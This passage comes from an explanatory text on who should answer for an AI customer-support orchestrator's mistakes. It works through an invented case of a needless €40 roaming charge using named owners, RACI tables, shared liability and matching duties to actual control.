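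### Assigning accountability in advance

Ana's company could avoid some of these arguments by deciding now who will answer for its AI. The simplest way is to name one owner for the orchestrator, such as the head of customer support. If Ana complained, the owner would have to find out what happened, explain it to her and make sure the company corrected the process, so nobody could end the discussion by blaming the orchestrator.

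One name covers many kinds of work, though. A RACI table separates them by listing who does each task (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), who gives advice (consulted) and who hears about the result (informed). Here "responsible" means only doing the work, which is yet another sense of the word. Normally, exactly one person answers for each task. Here is a possible table for the invented case.

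| Task | Does it | Answers for it | Gives advice | Hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's plan before offering a pack | Database agent | Head of support | Billing team | Orchestrator, Ben |
| Approve or refuse a charge | Ben | Ben | Ana, if he has questions | Orchestrator |
| Design the approval screen | Software team | Head of support | Ben | Other supervisors |
| Refund a needless charge | Billing team | Head of support | Ana | Ben, software team |
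| Test each new version of the model | Software team | Head of software | Model's developer | Head of support |

An AI agent can appear in the "does it" column of a RACI table but should never appear in the "answers for it" column. Filling in the table is mainly useful because it can reveal tasks that nobody has been assigned. In Ana's case, no one was assigned to make sure that the orchestrator read her plan, and an empty row would have shown this before she paid. But the table records what the company intends, and staff can easily ignore it. It also can't bind Ana or an outside developer who never agreed to it.

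A third option is for the law or a contract to make the model's developer and the deployer share liability. If their liability is joint, Ana can claim her entire loss from either of them, and whichever one pays can recover a share from the other. She doesn't have to prove which company's work was at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive uses this arrangement for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help with a €40 charge.

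The three options treat the parties quite differently.

| Party | One named owner | RACI table | Shared liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Gets an explanation, but needs a separate right to a refund | Same, but a refund has its own procedure | Can claim the money from either company |
| Ben | Safe from blame for the whole system, unless he is the owner | Answers only for his review | Little change, since the companies pay |
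| Employer | Knows whom to ask, but may overload one person | Can find tasks that nobody has | Pays Ana and may recover part of the loss |
| Model's developer | Not involved | Gives advice, with no duty to Ana | Pays a share if its model contributed |

Another way is to assign responsibility to whoever could prevent the loss most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 customers a year buy a needless €40 pack, losing €40,000 in total. Code that makes the database agent read the plan before any offer would cost the phone company €5,000 a year and prevent 90% of these sales. If the company has to refund every needless pack, it has a good reason to install the code, which would cut its yearly cost from €40,000 to €9,000 (€5,000 for the code and €4,000 in remaining refunds).

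If customers bear the loss instead, the company earns money from the mistakes and has no financial reason to act. If Ben had to pay, he would probably refuse more packs, including some that travellers needed. The developer might be able to make its model less trusting of customers, but it can't read Ana's plan. These invented figures therefore support making the phone company pay first. The answer could change if the developer had hidden a serious fault or released a new version without warning.

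### When the owner has no control

Naming an owner can also create a moral crumple zone. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, calls it "accountability-authority asymmetry" when workers remain accountable for results after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) makes a related criticism of companies that put an executive's name next to "AI governance" on a chart. If a manager gives an AI agent only a target, the system makes every decision about how to reach it, and the name on the chart "does less than you might think".

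Suppose Ana's company made Ben the orchestrator's owner. He still couldn't read the chat, change the instructions or stop the program, so the title wouldn't help him prevent the next needless charge. It would only make him easier to blame, and the experiments on shared control suggest that many people would accept this.

The best reply is to match each duty to the control that a person actually has. An owner needs to see what the system does, be able to change or stop it, and have time to do so, much as Ben needs information, time and the power to refuse before his approval means anything. In the invented case, the duties might look like this:

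- **Ana** should describe her phone honestly and correct herself if she notices a mistake. She shouldn't have to know the company's menus or price list.
- **Ben** should answer for how he judges the evidence in front of him. If the request had said "not checked" and he had approved it anyway, he would have had something to explain.
- **The head of support** should answer for the orchestrator's instructions, Ben's screen and the length of his queue, provided that she can change all three.
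- **The model's developer** should answer for telling its customers about known weaknesses, such as a tendency to believe whatever users say about their devices, and for warning them before it changes the model.
- **The company** should refund the €40 without waiting to find out which of its staff, if any, was at fault.

The company can use a drill to test whether the head of support has the control that her title implies. It could ask her to stop all sales of roaming packs through the chat, and time how long this takes. If she can do it in five minutes, she has that control. If she has to wait three days for the software department, either she needs the authority to act alone or the head of that department should take over this part of her duty.

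A company could abuse the principle by giving its staff so little control that none of them had to answer for anything. To prevent this, the company should answer for whatever no individual controls, because it decided who controls what. If nobody at Ana's company could have made the orchestrator read her plan, her complaint should go to the executive who approved the system's launch.
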